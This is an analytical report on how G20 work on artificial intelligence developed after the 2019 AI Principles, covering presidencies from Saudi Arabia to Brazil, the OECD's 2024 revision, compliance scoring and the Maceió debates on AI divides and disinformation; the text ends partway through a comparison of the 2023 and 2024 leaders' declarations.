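# G20 work on artificial intelligence after the 2019 AI Principles, 2020–2025

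## What the G20 agreed on AI in 2019 and how its texts are made

The Group of Twenty (G20) is an informal forum in which the governments of the world's major economies coordinate policy. In June 2019, under Japan's presidency, its members agreed on their first principles for artificial intelligence (AI). The non-binding G20 AI Principles contain five recommendations to governments and five principles for trustworthy AI, meaning AI that respects values such as fairness, transparency, safety and accountability. The members drew them from a recommendation of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly high-income countries. Six other governments held the G20 presidency between 2020 and 2025, from Saudi Arabia to South Africa. One view is that the G20 drifted in this period from trustworthy AI towards development and capacity in the Global South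 (roughly, developing and emerging countries). Whether that is right depends on what the 2019 text already contained and how far G20 documents commit anyone to action.

### How a G20 text comes about

The G20 consists of nineteen countries, the European Union and, since 2023, the African Union. *G20 and Artificial Intelligence*, a reference page by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), puts their combined share at 85% of world GDP, over 75% of international trade and about two-thirds of the world's population. One member holds the presidency for a year, setting the agenda, running the meetings and hosting the summit. The presidency changes hands on 1 December. CGTN (2025) reported that South Africa took over on that day in 2024 and that the United States would follow a year later. The previous and next presidencies support the current one, an arrangement known as the "troika". The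 group has no permanent secretariat to continue the previous year's work, so whether a project survives depends mostly on whether the next presidency wants it.

The G20 works in two tracks, one led by finance ministers and central bank governors and the other, which covers AI, by sherpas, the leaders' personal envoys. Officials negotiate texts in the Digital Economy Working Group (DEWG; until 2021 the Digital Economy Task Force), digital ministers adopt them, and the sherpas then negotiate the few sentences that reach the leaders' declaration. During Brazil's presidency, for example, its news service, G20 Brazil (2024), reported on 11 September 2024 that the working group had reached consensus on its texts, including on AI. Ministers met two days later, and leaders met in mid-November. International organisations contribute reports and toolkits as "knowledge partners", while engagement groups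 for business, labour, civil society and others send recommendations from outside the negotiation.

None of this creates legal duties. Ramburuth, Muthayan and colleagues observed the 2025 negotiations from inside, as resource partners to the South African team. In *South Africa's G20 Presidency in a Fragmented World* (2026), they describe a consensus-based forum of this kind as "inherently non-binding". They count 27 uses of "voluntary" in the 2025 leaders' declaration, compared with 8 in 2024 and 30 in 2023, and see a slight softening since 2024. The 2023 figure makes it hard to call that a trend, and the counts cover every subject from debt to food, so they are weak evidence about AI.

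G20 consensus can also be flexible. South Africa secured a declaration at the 2025 Johannesburg summit even though the United States boycotted the meeting and Argentina had reservations. The G20's *South Africa Summit: Leaders' Declaration* (2025) opens with "We, Leaders of the G20, who gathered in Johannesburg", which, as Ramburuth and colleagues explain, got round the American absence. The G20's *Osaka Leaders' Declaration* (2019) had begun "We, the Leaders of the G20, met in Osaka".

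### Declarations, chair's statements and verbs

A ministerial or leaders' declaration contains wording that the participating members accepted. Where they cannot agree, the presidency can publish a chair's statement or summary on its own authority. Some meetings produce both. At Tsukuba in June 2019, trade and digital ministers issued a joint statement, and the chairs added their own text on trade. Ibaraki Prefecture's record of the meeting (2020) reproduces that text, which gives the "Chairs' assessment of the broadly shared views". At Maceió in 2024, the digital ministers agreed on a declaration, while a separate G20 chair's statement (2024) recorded that members disagreed over whether Ukraine and Gaza belonged on the G20's agenda.

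In 2025 the digital ministers and the ministers of a new AI task force both met in Cape Town. According to METI, Japan's economy ministry, the outcomes of both meetings were issued as chair's statements. A chair's statement is good evidence of what the presidency wanted and what ministers discussed, but weak evidence that any particular government agreed.

The force of a statement in a declaration depends largely on its verb. There appears to be no official G20 glossary, so the ranking below is based on usage, and a negotiator might well order the last two verbs differently.

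| Verb | What it usually conveys | G20, Osaka 2019 | G20, Johannesburg 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorse | Members adopt a document as their own | Principles for Quality Infrastructure Investment | Finance ministers' declaration on debt sustainability |
| Welcome | Members approve of it, with less commitment to its contents | G20 AI Principles | Critical Minerals Framework |
| Note, take note of | Members register that it exists | E-commerce talks among some members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) | Voluntary principles for industrialisation hubs |
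| Acknowledge | Members grant a fact, a need or a role | Need to speed up efforts on women's employment | Role of industrial policy in resilience and growth |

Three G20 members had refused to join the e-commerce talks, so leaders could hardly welcome the talks in their text. Instead, they "note" them and, in the same sentence, "reaffirm the importance" of the WTO's own work programme on e-commerce, which is open to all WTO members.

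Reporting often blurs these distinctions. Digital Watch's headline *G20 Digital Economy Ministers endorse AI principles* uses "endorse", a verb that neither ministers nor leaders applied to the principles in 2019. The G20 Research Group, a University of Toronto project that catalogues leaders' promises, is more careful. Its list of Osaka commitments includes the words "commit to a human-centered approach to AI" and puts the welcome of the principles in square brackets. On that reading, leaders committed to the approach, and the principles are context for it.

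### The ten points of 2019

The OECD adopted its text less than three weeks before the G20. According to the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a group of more than 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions, civil society and academia met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. OECD officials used the group's work to prepare a draft, and ministers adopted the recommendation, the first intergovernmental standard on AI, on 22 May. OECD recommendations are not legally binding either, but they carry a political commitment, and adherents are expected to do their best to implement them.

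CR International's *OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence adopted & inspirational for G20* lists the first signatories as the OECD's 36 members at the time plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. Six G20 countries were not among them: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. They joined the G20 version, which had softer terms. Four of the six held the G20 presidency between 2020 and 2025, so governments that had not signed the original led most of the follow-up.

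The annex containing the *G20 AI Principles* (2019) has two sections. Section 1 addresses mainly "AI actors", roughly those who build, deploy or run AI systems:

- Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: use AI to benefit people and the planet, including by reducing inequalities.
- Human-centred values and fairness: respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, with safeguards such as room for human decision.
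- Transparency and explainability: let people know when they are dealing with AI, understand its results and challenge them.
- Robustness, security and safety: keep systems working safely throughout their life, with traceable data and decisions and continuous risk management.
- Accountability: answer for the system's proper functioning and for the other four principles.

Section 2 addresses governments:

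- Invest in AI research and development, and in open and representative datasets.
- Foster a digital ecosystem, meaning infrastructure and ways to share data and knowledge.
- Shape an enabling policy environment, with controlled testing and a review of existing rules.
- Build human capacity and prepare workers for changes in the labour market.
- Cooperate internationally, including on technical standards and on metrics of progress.

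The opening line of the G20 annex "supports" the principles in Section 1 but only "takes note of" the recommendations in Section 2, whereas the OECD text recommends that its adherents implement both. The weaker wording covers the recommendations on skills and international cooperation, on which any later work on capacity would build, and the clause that asks governments to gather evidence on whether the principles were being implemented. In 2020, under the Saudi presidency, ministers supported both sections and noted a list of national policies for advancing them, according to the text carried in Eye of Riyadh's *G20 Digital Economy Ministers agree to realize digital technologies*.

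In the G20's *Ministerial Statement on Trade and Digital Economy* (2019), agreed at Tsukuba on 8 and 9 June, ministers committed to a human-centred approach to AI "guided by" the AI Principles, which they attached and called non-binding. Three weeks later, in the G20's Osaka declaration, leaders committed to the same approach and welcomed "the non-binding G20 AI Principles". Neither text sets a deadline for acting on the principles or requires members to report.

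### Developing countries were already there

The Tsukuba ministers treated AI as a matter of inclusion as well as trust. In the overview of the G20's ministerial statement, they promised "special attention to developing countries and underrepresented populations" in digital policy generally, and they used almost the same phrase when describing the purpose of the annex's guidance to policy makers on AI. They listed "new digital divides and the need for AI capacity building" among the challenges AI may bring, and recognised the need to promote capacity building and skills. They also drew attention to micro, small and medium-sized enterprises (MSMEs), which face disproportionately high costs in adopting AI. The annex opens with inclusive growth and lower inequality, and its recommendation on cooperation includes developing countries among the governments that should advance the principles.

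The G20 leaders' Osaka declaration left out most of this. Its AI passage links responsible AI to an inclusive society and to the Sustainable Development Goals, the United Nations' targets for 2030, but does not mention AI capacity building or developing countries. The G20's turn towards development after 2019 therefore looks sharper in a comparison of leaders' declarations alone than in one that starts from the ministers' text.

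Still, the ministers gave development little attention. On AI they offered to work together on research, policy development and information sharing, partly through an existing online repository of digital policies. They specified no funding, computing resources or programme for countries that lacked them. A later presidency could add much of this without changing the subject. Since the word "development" was in the text from the start, evidence of a real shift has to come from details of this kind.

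### The Osaka Track was a different text

The G20's dispute in 2019 was about data, though some accounts suggest that the AI Principles divided the group. On 28 June, during the Osaka summit, Japan's prime minister, Shinzo Abe, hosted a side event that lasted about ten minutes, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Leaders' Special Event*. It produced a separate declaration launching the "Osaka Track", a push for international rules on data flows and electronic commerce. The rules were to be pursued through WTO negotiations that only 78 of its members had joined.

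Global Affairs Canada's copy of the *Osaka Declaration on Digital Economy* (2019) lists 24 signatories, including the European Union. Of the G20's members at the time, only India, Indonesia and South Africa are not listed. The declaration does not mention AI.

Their reasons concerned who writes the rules and who profits from the data. Palit (2019) points out that all three had already stayed out of the WTO e-commerce talks. India's foreign secretary, quoted in Inc42's *G20 Summit*, called data a new form of wealth and wanted any negotiation on it kept within the WTO. The Osaka Track concerned talks at the WTO, but only some WTO members were taking part. Kanth (2019), in *South countries reject "Osaka Track" legitimising e-com pluri-talks*, treats this as the main point of dispute. Relying on unnamed participants, he reports that the three refused to legitimise negotiations among a subset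 of members. An Indonesian foreign ministry official gave another reason in The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia's G20 abstention result of data protection concerns* (2019), saying that countries with stronger technology might exploit Indonesians' personal data.

The three governments declined the side declaration, but the main leaders' declaration, which contains the AI Principles, was issued in the name of all the members. It even includes Abe's slogan "data free flow with trust", next to a line saying that domestic and international legal frameworks should be respected. The main declaration also shows where members disagreed. On climate, as CSIS's *Parsing the Osaka G20 Communiqué* recounts, 19 members endorsed common language and the United States set out its own position in a separate paragraph. The passage on AI contains no separate position of this kind.

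Stal (2024), for example, mixes the Osaka Track with the AI Principles in *AI and the G20*. He introduces them together, then writes that India and South Africa boycotted "the framework", objecting to "the Osaka Track and its associated principles". A reader could easily conclude that India rejected the AI Principles in 2019, but the G20 texts don't support that.

### The OECD moved on in 2024

The G20 took its principles from the OECD's recommendation on AI, which has since changed. The OECD updated its definition of an AI system in November 2023 and revised the recommendation more broadly on 3 May 2024. The revision added language on misinformation and disinformation, and on being able to override, repair or retire a system that risks causing undue harm. The OECD also made environmental sustainability explicit, asked governments to make their AI rules work together across borders, and moved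 traceability and risk management from the safety principle to the accountability principle. In its announcement, the OECD (2024) attributed the revision to the rise of general-purpose and generative AI, and counted 47 adherents, by then including the European Union.

The G20 does not seem to have adopted the OECD's revised wording. Four months after the revision, G20 digital ministers reaffirmed "the G20 AI principles" in the *Maceió Ministerial Declaration on Digital Inclusion for All* (2024) without mentioning the new OECD text. In the same sentence, they mentioned a 2021 recommendation on AI ethics by UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, so brevity alone does not explain the omission. G20 leaders repeated the ministers' wording in their Rio de Janeiro declaration that November.

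In September 2025, the *Chair's Statement* (2025) from the G20's AI task force in Cape Town referred more specifically to the principles "adopted in 2019", but it was issued only on the presidency's authority. Leaders reaffirmed the principles again in Johannesburg two months later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *G20 Leaders adopted Declaration in South Africa Summit*.

The 2019 annex therefore remains the G20's reference text. The OECD's change to its definition of an AI system has no direct counterpart in the annex, which never defined the term. Other differences are more substantive. The annex does not cover disinformation or shutting down a misbehaving system. It also still refers to "digital technologies and infrastructure" among the things governments should help provide, while the revised OECD recommendation specifies "computational and connectivity infrastructure".

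## 2020 to 2022: Saudi Arabia, Italy and Indonesia

Saudi Arabia held the first presidency after the G20 adopted its AI Principles. Digital ministers met on 22 July 2020, and the first thematic heading in the G20 (2020) ministerial declaration is "Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence", followed by data flows, smart cities, measurement and security. Under that heading, ministers supported the 2019 annex and wrote that "We each commit to advance" the principles, "in accordance with national priorities". This committed each country individually, whereas in 2019 ministers had not promised to act on the principles at home. The reference to national priorities weakens this commitment considerably, because a government that did nothing about explainability could answer that explainability was not a national priority.

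Ministers attached a list of national AI policies to their declaration as "a first step". They noted this annex but welcomed the other three, on smart mobility, measuring the digital economy and digital security. The AI annex says that listing a policy "does not imply endorsement by G20 countries", which may explain the weaker verb. Governments with approaches as different as Canada's and China's could therefore exchange examples without approving of each other's policies.

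### A stocktake of national policies

The Saudi presidency sent members and guest countries a short questionnaire, and the OECD compiled the answers. According to the OECD's *Examples of AI National Policies* (2020), the background report to the annex, each government could submit up to two policies that supported any of the five principles and up to two that followed the recommendations to governments. Seventeen member countries, the European Commission and four guests replied. The OECD used its own policy database for India and had no information on South Africa. It filed each example under one of the ten principles, using the government's choice if it had indicated one.

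The examples varied widely in how binding they were. Canada submitted a directive on automated decision-making that applies to federal systems developed or bought after 1 April 2020. Departments must assess a system's risks with a standard questionnaire and publish the result, or face consequences. Singapore, a guest, offered guidance for companies, with a self-assessment guide that more than 60 organisations had contributed to. Germany was spending €11 million on ten research projects to make machine learning more transparent and easier to explain.

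The OECD sorted the policy examples under the five principles, which revealed a gap. The table shows the number of examples under each principle and a typical entry from the ministers' annex.

| Principle | Examples in the OECD report | Typical entry in the ministers' annex |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive growth and well-being | 20 | National AI strategies |
| Human-centred values and fairness | 5 | AI ethics principles |
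| Transparency and explainability | 1 | Directives on automated decisions |
| Robustness, security and safety | 0 | Research into practical safety tools |
| Accountability | 0 | Guidance on internal governance |

Part of the imbalance comes from how the policies were classified. Most national strategies that touched on all five principles were listed under inclusive growth, and Canada's directive, the only example under transparency, also covers security and accountability. Still, the OECD concluded that few policies focused mainly on safety or accountability, and saw room for more emphasis on both.

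The imbalance is not apparent from the ministers' annex, which omits the OECD's conclusion about it and replaces the country cases with general descriptions. Under each heading that was empty in the OECD report, the annex lists two entries, which refer to broader guidelines and research programmes.

The annex includes other caveats. Its list is neither exhaustive nor prescriptive, and few of the policies had existed long enough to be evaluated. Brazil was still consulting on its AI strategy, Indonesia was finalising its own, and Argentina had yet to implement its plan. Governments also chose their own examples and could submit only a few. The list therefore can't show how well any country followed the principles, but it is a useful record of what governments were trying in early 2020.

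The OECD report describes very little help for other countries. A box on health mentions one such programme, Germany's FAIR Forward initiative, which supports AI innovation and local technical know-how in partner countries in Africa and Asia. The annex's three entries on international cooperation cover work in international organisations, technical standards and joint initiatives, but not aid of this kind.

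### The pandemic as a test case

The Saudi presidency also tried to apply the principles to the COVID-19 pandemic. On 1 June 2020 it held an event on "Trustworthy AI in Pandemic Response", and it sent governments short questionnaires on AI in health and education. According to the official summary of the G20 (2020) AI dialogue, everyday use of AI in health care was still extremely limited, although AI had helped to spot the outbreak and was helping doctors identify cases from lung scans.

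Participants saw a conflict between protecting patients' data and using it to build better systems. They also worried that systems trained on clean data from a single setting would fail in a fast-moving crisis. Evidence that the tools worked was limited, so they suggested more monitoring and impact assessment, especially of applications that governments had rolled out quickly. In their July declaration, ministers welcomed the dialogue and noted the summary, but they wrote nothing as specific about AI.

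Civil 20, the engagement group for civil society, wanted firmer limits. Its speaker was Hore, a policy officer at the advocacy organisation RESULTS UK. Her *C20 Intervention during the G20 Digital Economy Taskforce Dialogue on Trustworthy AI* argued that AI could not replace investment in health systems. A contact-tracing app, for example, needs testing services and human tracers, and it misses people without smartphones. Hore wanted laws and independent oversight in place before governments introduced such tools, to stop them from using the pandemic to expand surveillance. She also asked that the populations whose data improved an AI system be able to afford to use it.

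The official summary covers privacy and the digital divide, but it mentions surveillance only as a use of AI against the virus. It omits affordability, the point most directly relevant to poorer countries.

The G20's *Leaders' Declaration* (2020), from the Riyadh summit in November, kept little of this. Its paragraph on the digital economy contains one sentence on AI, in which leaders promised to keep promoting discussions "to advance innovation and a human-centered approach" to AI and took note of the policy examples. They did not repeat the ministers' commitment to advance the principles, and they dropped the word "trustworthy". The pandemic and its economic effects dominated the summit. In *The 2020 G20 Riyadh Summit Commitments*, written for the G20 Research Group, Warren (2020) counted 107 commitments by leaders, including three on the digital economy and one on AI.

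### Italy turns to small firms

Italy's presidency shifted the focus from what governments were doing about AI to which businesses were using it. In their declaration of 5 August 2021 in Trieste, G20 digital ministers wrote that uptake by firms was "still low" (G20, 2021). They saw "significant gaps" between large firms and MSMEs in developing and using AI, "in particular in developing countries".

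The subject was not new, since ministers had already drawn attention to small firms' costs in 2019. This time they devoted an annex to it, and they welcomed the annex where their predecessors had only noted the Saudi one. It sets out five obstacles and possible remedies for each:

- **Skills:** Managers may not know what AI can and cannot do, and workers need training to use it. Governments could publish guidelines written for small firms and connect them with universities.
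- **Data:** Small firms often lack the data to train or run a system, or the staff to organise what they have. Remedies include public data infrastructure, incentives for large companies to share data, and competition policy where the cost or terms of access shut smaller firms out.
- **Finance:** AI costs money up front and may take time to pay off. Much of the spending goes on software, data and skills, which make poor collateral for a loan. Governments could share risk with private investors and make it easier to borrow against intellectual property.
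- **Networks:** Small firms depend more on outside knowledge but have fewer links to the companies and laboratories that hold it. The annex suggests shared testing facilities, better access to specialised hardware, and public contracts with requirements that a small supplier can meet.
- **Business environment:** Administrative burdens weigh more heavily on a small company. Governments could write rules with small firms in mind and use regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision.

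The text still covered trust. Ministers wanted small firms to adopt AI that was "human-centred, fair, transparent, robust, accountable", among other qualities, and the annex includes a request for governments to inform these firms about the AI Principles. But the remedies are mostly about getting AI into use. The annex has far less on how a company with ten employees should check a system for bias or respond when a product it has bought goes wrong.

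The annex mentions developing countries mainly when describing problems. It recognises that costs are a particular burden for small firms in these countries, but none of its remedies is specific to developing countries, and no government offered another money or computing power. The reference to specialised hardware is the closest the annex comes to later debates about computing capacity. It is more specific than anything in the 2019 annex, but it concerns access for small AI developers, "including in lagging sectors and regions".

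Ministers also set no target for adoption, but they called for better and more comparable data on the spread and effects of AI. These data were needed to tell whether the gap between large and small firms was closing.

The leaders took up the Italian theme in Rome that October. Their declaration, as reproduced by the G20 Research Group, promises more support for MSMEs in the digital economy. It then commits the leaders to "advance the implementation of the G20 AI Principles" while considering the needs of MSMEs and start-ups, in order "to encourage competition and innovation". The *2021 G20 Rome Summit Final Compliance Report* (Dawe, Dobson and Ignatov, 2022) contains the full commitment and gives members an average score of 73% for keeping it.

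This was clearly stronger than the Riyadh commitment, in which leaders had promised only to promote discussions. The sentence omitted the ministers' remark about developing countries. Digital policy in general also took up more of the summit's output. Warren (2021), in *The 2021 G20 Rome Summit Commitments*, counted 26 commitments on the digital economy out of 225, or 12%, compared with 3% the year before.

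### A permanent working group

The most durable change of these years may have been the conversion of the Digital Economy Task Force, which dated from 2017, into the Digital Economy Working Group (DEWG). Ministers welcomed talks on the change in Riyadh and agreed to it in Trieste, and the G20 declaration includes the new group's terms of reference. The DEWG meets at least twice a year and reports annually to leaders, ministers and sherpas "as appropriate". Members review its terms and status every three years.

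The terms call for the group, now a permanent forum for digital policy, to honour commitments from earlier summits and ministerial meetings, which in principle covers the AI Principles. But the terms do not mention AI, and each presidency draws up the year's agenda, subject to consensus among members, so AI is not guaranteed a place on it.

### Bali: no AI priority and no declaration

In June 2020, participants in the pandemic dialogue discussed keeping AI on the G20's agenda for the long term, Saudi Gazette (2020) reported. Indonesia's three digital priorities for 2022 were connectivity and recovery from the pandemic, digital skills and literacy, and cross-border data flows. AI was not among them. Ministers in Trieste had welcomed Indonesia's proposal to work on recovery, skills and data flows six months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the war does not explain the omission.

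The war does seem to explain why ministers did not agree on a declaration when they met in Bali on 1 September 2022. Johnny G. Plate, the Indonesian minister who chaired the meeting, presented the outcome as a success. Indonesia's state news agency, ANTARA (2022), reported that the meeting had "yielded a consensus document", referring to the chair's summary. It quoted Plate as saying that all members of the working group agreed on the summary's substantive content.

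According to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of G20 Digital Economy Ministerial Meeting* (2022), ministers adopted no declaration because talks on the text had already failed in the working group. The paper doesn't identify the issue that blocked agreement.

Plate's letter to ministers, dated 21 September, largely reconciles the two. In the G20's *Minister's Letter and Chair's Summary* (2022), he acknowledged that members had not reached consensus on a declaration. He recorded that several members had condemned Russia's war and its effects on the digital economy. Others had objected that the subject lay outside the working group's mandate and did not belong in its texts, citing the 2021 terms of reference that had made the group permanent. The summary also includes a view denouncing attempts to disrupt economic relations, which sounds like a complaint about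 sanctions, but it does not name the member who expressed it.

Officials had probably settled most or all of the paragraphs on the three priorities but could not agree on what to write about the war. Plate's claim of consensus on substance is plausible, but it is the presidency's description of its own text. According to the letter, ministers "broadly" reached consensus on the substantive issues, while the summary omits "broadly".

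However much the G20 digital ministers agreed on in 2022, little of it concerned AI. The main text of the G20 summary mentions AI once, in a list of technologies that employers need workers to be able to use, alongside cloud computing and quantum computing. It does not mention the AI Principles. Its development content covers other subjects, such as an initiative for "smart" villages and islands that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, runs with poorer and more isolated countries in mind.

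### Did these years add anything?

Stal covers the period in two sentences of an essay on the 2024 summit, writing that Riyadh, Rome and Bali reinforced existing commitments without any groundbreaking change. This is mostly right about the commitments. In Riyadh, ministers promised to advance the principles but included a wide exemption, and the leaders promised only further discussion. Rome's promise was firmer, but its new element, attention to small firms, came from a concern that ministers had already raised in 2019. "Reinforced" is too generous for the digital ministers' meeting in Bali, because the chair's summary left out the principles.

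The criticism applies less to the annexes. The Saudi stocktake gave governments a first comparison of what they were doing under each principle, and the OECD's report showed that safety and accountability lagged behind. Italy's annex took a general concern about small firms and set out specific policies in areas such as collateral, data access and public contracts. Both annexes added to the 2019 text, though neither was binding.

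The three presidencies also fit poorly with the idea of a steady move towards the Global South. The main change between 2020 and 2021 was a shift in focus from trustworthy AI in general to its adoption by business, and in 2022 the digital ministers largely set AI aside. The larger missed opportunity was to follow up on existing policies. In 2020 the OECD had urged governments to plan for evaluation while their policies were still new. Ministers in Trieste promised to build on the Saudi examples, but neither their declaration nor the Bali summary contains a review of whether those policies had worked.

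## 2023 and 2024: India and Brazil

Digital ministers had largely set AI aside in 2022, but G20 leaders gave it its own heading at their New Delhi summit in September 2023. In 2024, Brazil made AI one of four digital topics. By then ministers were arguing at some length that AI could leave poorer countries further behind.

### New Delhi: three pledges and a promise to talk

The AI paragraph in the G20 (2023) leaders' declaration opens with the prosperity that AI promises. It then lists what governments must address to ensure responsible use, including human rights, transparency, fairness, safety, human oversight and data protection. Leaders promised to "promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI", and they added three pledges:

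- to reaffirm their commitment to the G20 AI Principles, and try to share information on using AI in the digital economy
- to pursue "a pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach" that maximises AI's benefits and takes its risks into account
- to promote responsible AI for achieving the Sustainable Development Goals.

The first pledge is weaker than the leaders' commitment in Rome to advance the implementation of the principles. The second resembles the 2019 recommendation on an enabling policy environment. The wording "regulatory/governance" probably made it easier for governments that did not want AI laws to accept. In the third, leaders turned a link they had already drawn in Osaka into a promise, but did not explain how they would keep it.

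The leaders' promise on international governance went beyond the 2019 annex, whose recommendations covered cooperation between governments on matters such as technical standards. International governance could also include common rules or a new institution. But the leaders promised only to discuss it, and they chose no forum or date.

India put more of its effort into digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems, such as those for identity and payments, on which governments and companies can build services. Leaders welcomed a framework for these systems and India's plan for an online repository of them. They also took note of the One Future Alliance, an Indian proposal to give low- and middle-income countries training, technical assistance and funding for such infrastructure.

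The AI paragraph contains no such offer. In it, leaders wanted to share AI's benefits "equitably" but did not mention developing countries or capacity building. The most development-focused part of India's digital agenda was mostly not about AI.

Digital ministers had paid AI even less attention when they met in Bengaluru on 19 August. The main text of the G20's *Outcome Document and Chair's Statement* (2023) covers digital public infrastructure, security and skills. It mentions AI once, in a list of subjects that Brazil planned to take up, and omits the AI Principles. The leaders' paragraph therefore probably came from the sherpas' negotiations rather than the working group.

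In Bengaluru, members avoided the problem that had blocked a declaration in Bali. They all agreed to the whole document except a paragraph on the war in Ukraine, which Russia rejected. That paragraph therefore had the status of a chair's summary.

In New Delhi, leaders also welcomed the African Union as a permanent member. Brazil's presidency was the African Union's first full year in the group, and the 2024 declarations give much more attention to developing countries' access to AI. The timing alone doesn't show that the African Union caused this change, because Brazil had put inequality at the centre of its whole agenda and had announced AI as a topic before the African Union joined.

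### How the governance pledge scored 100%

Each year the G20 Research Group checks whether members have kept a selection of their leaders' promises. It gives each member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance, and −1 for failure or action in the opposite direction (G20 Research Group, 2025). The group then averages the scores and converts the average to a percentage, with −1 as 0% and +1 as 100%, so if every member complied only partially, the result would be 50%.

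The group assessed nine commitments from the New Delhi summit, including the promise to discuss international governance. In *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report*, Raina and Batra (2024) gave a member +1 if it had acted both to promote international cooperation and to further discussions on governance. Acting only on cooperation earned 0, and a member that had done neither would have received −1. The action did not have to be new, and a verbal affirmation could count.

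Raina and Batra's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Interim Compliance Report* (2024) covers the period to 19 May 2024. Eighteen of the 20 members received +1, while Argentina and Mexico received 0, for an average of +0.90, or 95%. By the final cut-off on 10 October, all 20 members had +1, for a score of 100%.

Argentina's interim evidence consisted of a seminar on AI and web accessibility, a regional conference on AI and digital sovereignty, and a UN General Assembly resolution that it had supported in March 2024. The analysts counted the resolution as cooperation but found no strong action on governance. For the final report they added several items:

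- Argentina joined a group of countries that support the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which produced voluntary principles and a code of conduct.
- It took part in adopting the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights.
- Its lower house co-hosted a regional summit of parliamentarians on AI.
- It supported a second UN resolution, in July.
- G20 labour and digital ministers issued declarations that covered AI.

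Some of this evidence is weak. The General Assembly adopted both resolutions by consensus, so they show little about Argentina in particular. The ministers' declarations also count, so members partly kept one G20 promise by issuing more G20 texts. Argentina joined the Hiroshima group on 2 May and countries adopted the convention on 17 May, both before the interim cut-off, so Argentina's improvement came partly from evidence that the interim report had left out. The final report also credits Argentina with signing the convention, but its dated entry records only the adoption of the text, which comes before signature.

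The Rome pledge to implement the AI Principles scored only 73%, but the test was much harder. Dawe and colleagues required strong action in all five policy areas of the principles' second section, with some of it aimed at small firms. Funding, legislation and new institutions qualified, but declarations of intent and participation in talks did not. Ten members received +1, nine received 0 and South Africa received −1. The test was still generous in places, since Argentina's +1 rested partly on general innovation grants with no obvious connection to AI. Because the tests differed, the rise from 73% to 100% is not evidence that members became more diligent.

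The New Delhi score counts activity and not effect. This is fair because leaders promised only to promote cooperation and discussion, not to make AI systems safer, and their governments did promote both.

The fault lies mostly with the pledge. This reply is incomplete, though, because the same sentence also gives the purpose of the discussions, which is to unlock AI's potential, share its benefits equitably and mitigate its risks. Raina and Batra describe this purpose as the commitment's main target, but their scoring does not measure progress towards it. The 100% score is reasonable as a record of participation. It is also high by historical standards, since Rapson and Kirton (2024) found that members had fully met only 54% of G20 leaders' commitments. The difference seems more likely to reflect an easy promise than unusual effort.

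### Maceió: the case that AI widens divides

G20 digital ministers met in Maceió, Brazil, on 13 September 2024. The AI section of their declaration is titled "Artificial intelligence for inclusive sustainable development and inequality reduction". Ministers noted that countries differ widely in their capacity to develop and use AI, while AI systems often have global reach. If the data behind a system do not represent the people who use it, the system may reinforce discrimination. Countries that lack skills, data and computing power will also find it harder to help develop AI or benefit from it. AI could therefore widen existing gaps within and between countries.

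Renata Mielli, an adviser at Brazil's science ministry, made a similar point in remarks reported by the presidency's news service, G20 Brasil (2024). She said that only a few countries had developed the technology, even though people used it worldwide. She wanted each country to be able to develop AI that reflected its own languages and cultures.

The British government's copy of the declaration (G20, 2024) omits part of this argument, skipping from paragraph 19 to paragraph 21. The Brazilian original, which Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications has also published, contains a paragraph 20 on the disparities between developed and developing countries and on representative datasets. heise online's report on the meeting, *G20 countries want to guarantee equal opportunities in and with AI worldwide*, includes material from the same paragraph. The gap in the numbering suggests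 a copying error rather than a British reservation.

As remedies, ministers called for capacity building, joint research, knowledge sharing and voluntary technology transfer. They wanted all countries, especially developing ones, to be able to build expertise, use "data and compute resources" and benefit from open-source technology and open data. The 2019 and Trieste annexes had not addressed computing power for whole countries, so this was an important addition.

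However, no government offered computing power. Technology transfer would be voluntary and "on mutually agreed terms", so the owners of the technology would decide whether to share it. Ministers also set no budget or deadline for the other remedies.

UNESCO helped Brazil produce two documents on preparing for AI. One is a toolkit for assessing a country's AI readiness and capacity, and the declaration records only that the presidency presented it. Ministers welcomed and annexed the other, a paper on "enabling resources" such as infrastructure, skills, data and research capacity. According to the paper, most G20 members and guests were developing institutions for AI and bringing it into secondary and higher education, but scientific output and patents varied widely between countries.

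The paper recommends targeted support for low- and middle-income countries, partly so that they can determine their own "digital and AI future", but it does not estimate how much computing power or money they need. It also notes that few G20 countries had detailed strategies for measuring their total spending on AI research. Without those totals, governments would struggle to tell whether the gap was narrowing.

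### AI and disinformation

The Maceió declaration was the first by G20 ministers to address disinformation, according to G20 Brasil. The ministers wrote that AI and other new technologies had dramatically affected the speed, scale and reach of false information and hate speech. They wanted AI systems that personalise, moderate or generate content to be transparent, auditable and under human oversight. They also thought technical records of where content comes from might help people identify AI-generated material.

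A separate annex sets out policy options, including giving independent researchers access to data from platforms and AI systems while protecting privacy and industrial secrets. Governments could choose regulation, self-regulation or a mixture of the two. Unlike the OECD, G20 ministers dealt with disinformation separately instead of adding it to their AI principles.

Heise online reported that Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, saw the declaration as an important step towards a global understanding on AI regulation. That seems generous, because ministers committed to policies that are "risk-based and human-centric, development-oriented, innovation-friendly", which could describe either strict regulation or very little regulation.

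### Rio: what leaders kept and added

Leaders met in Rio de Janeiro on 18 and 19 November. The G20 (2024) leaders' declaration covers AI in its chapter on reforming global governance, whereas the New Delhi declaration had covered it in the chapter on technology. Paragraph 77 reuses much of the New Delhi text, including its first sentence word for word. Paragraphs 78 and 79 cover work and next steps.

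| Subject | New Delhi AI paragraph, 2023 | Rio AI paragraphs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference texts | G20 AI Principles | G20 AI Principles and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics |
| Regulation | Leaders "will pursue" a pro-innovation approach that takes risks into account | Leaders "will seek to promote" a pro-innovation approach that limits risks |
| International governance | More discussion | More discussion, with developed and developing countries heard and a role for the UN |
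| Developing countries | No mention | Call for cooperation and capacity building |
| Generative AI | No mention | Opportunities and challenges |
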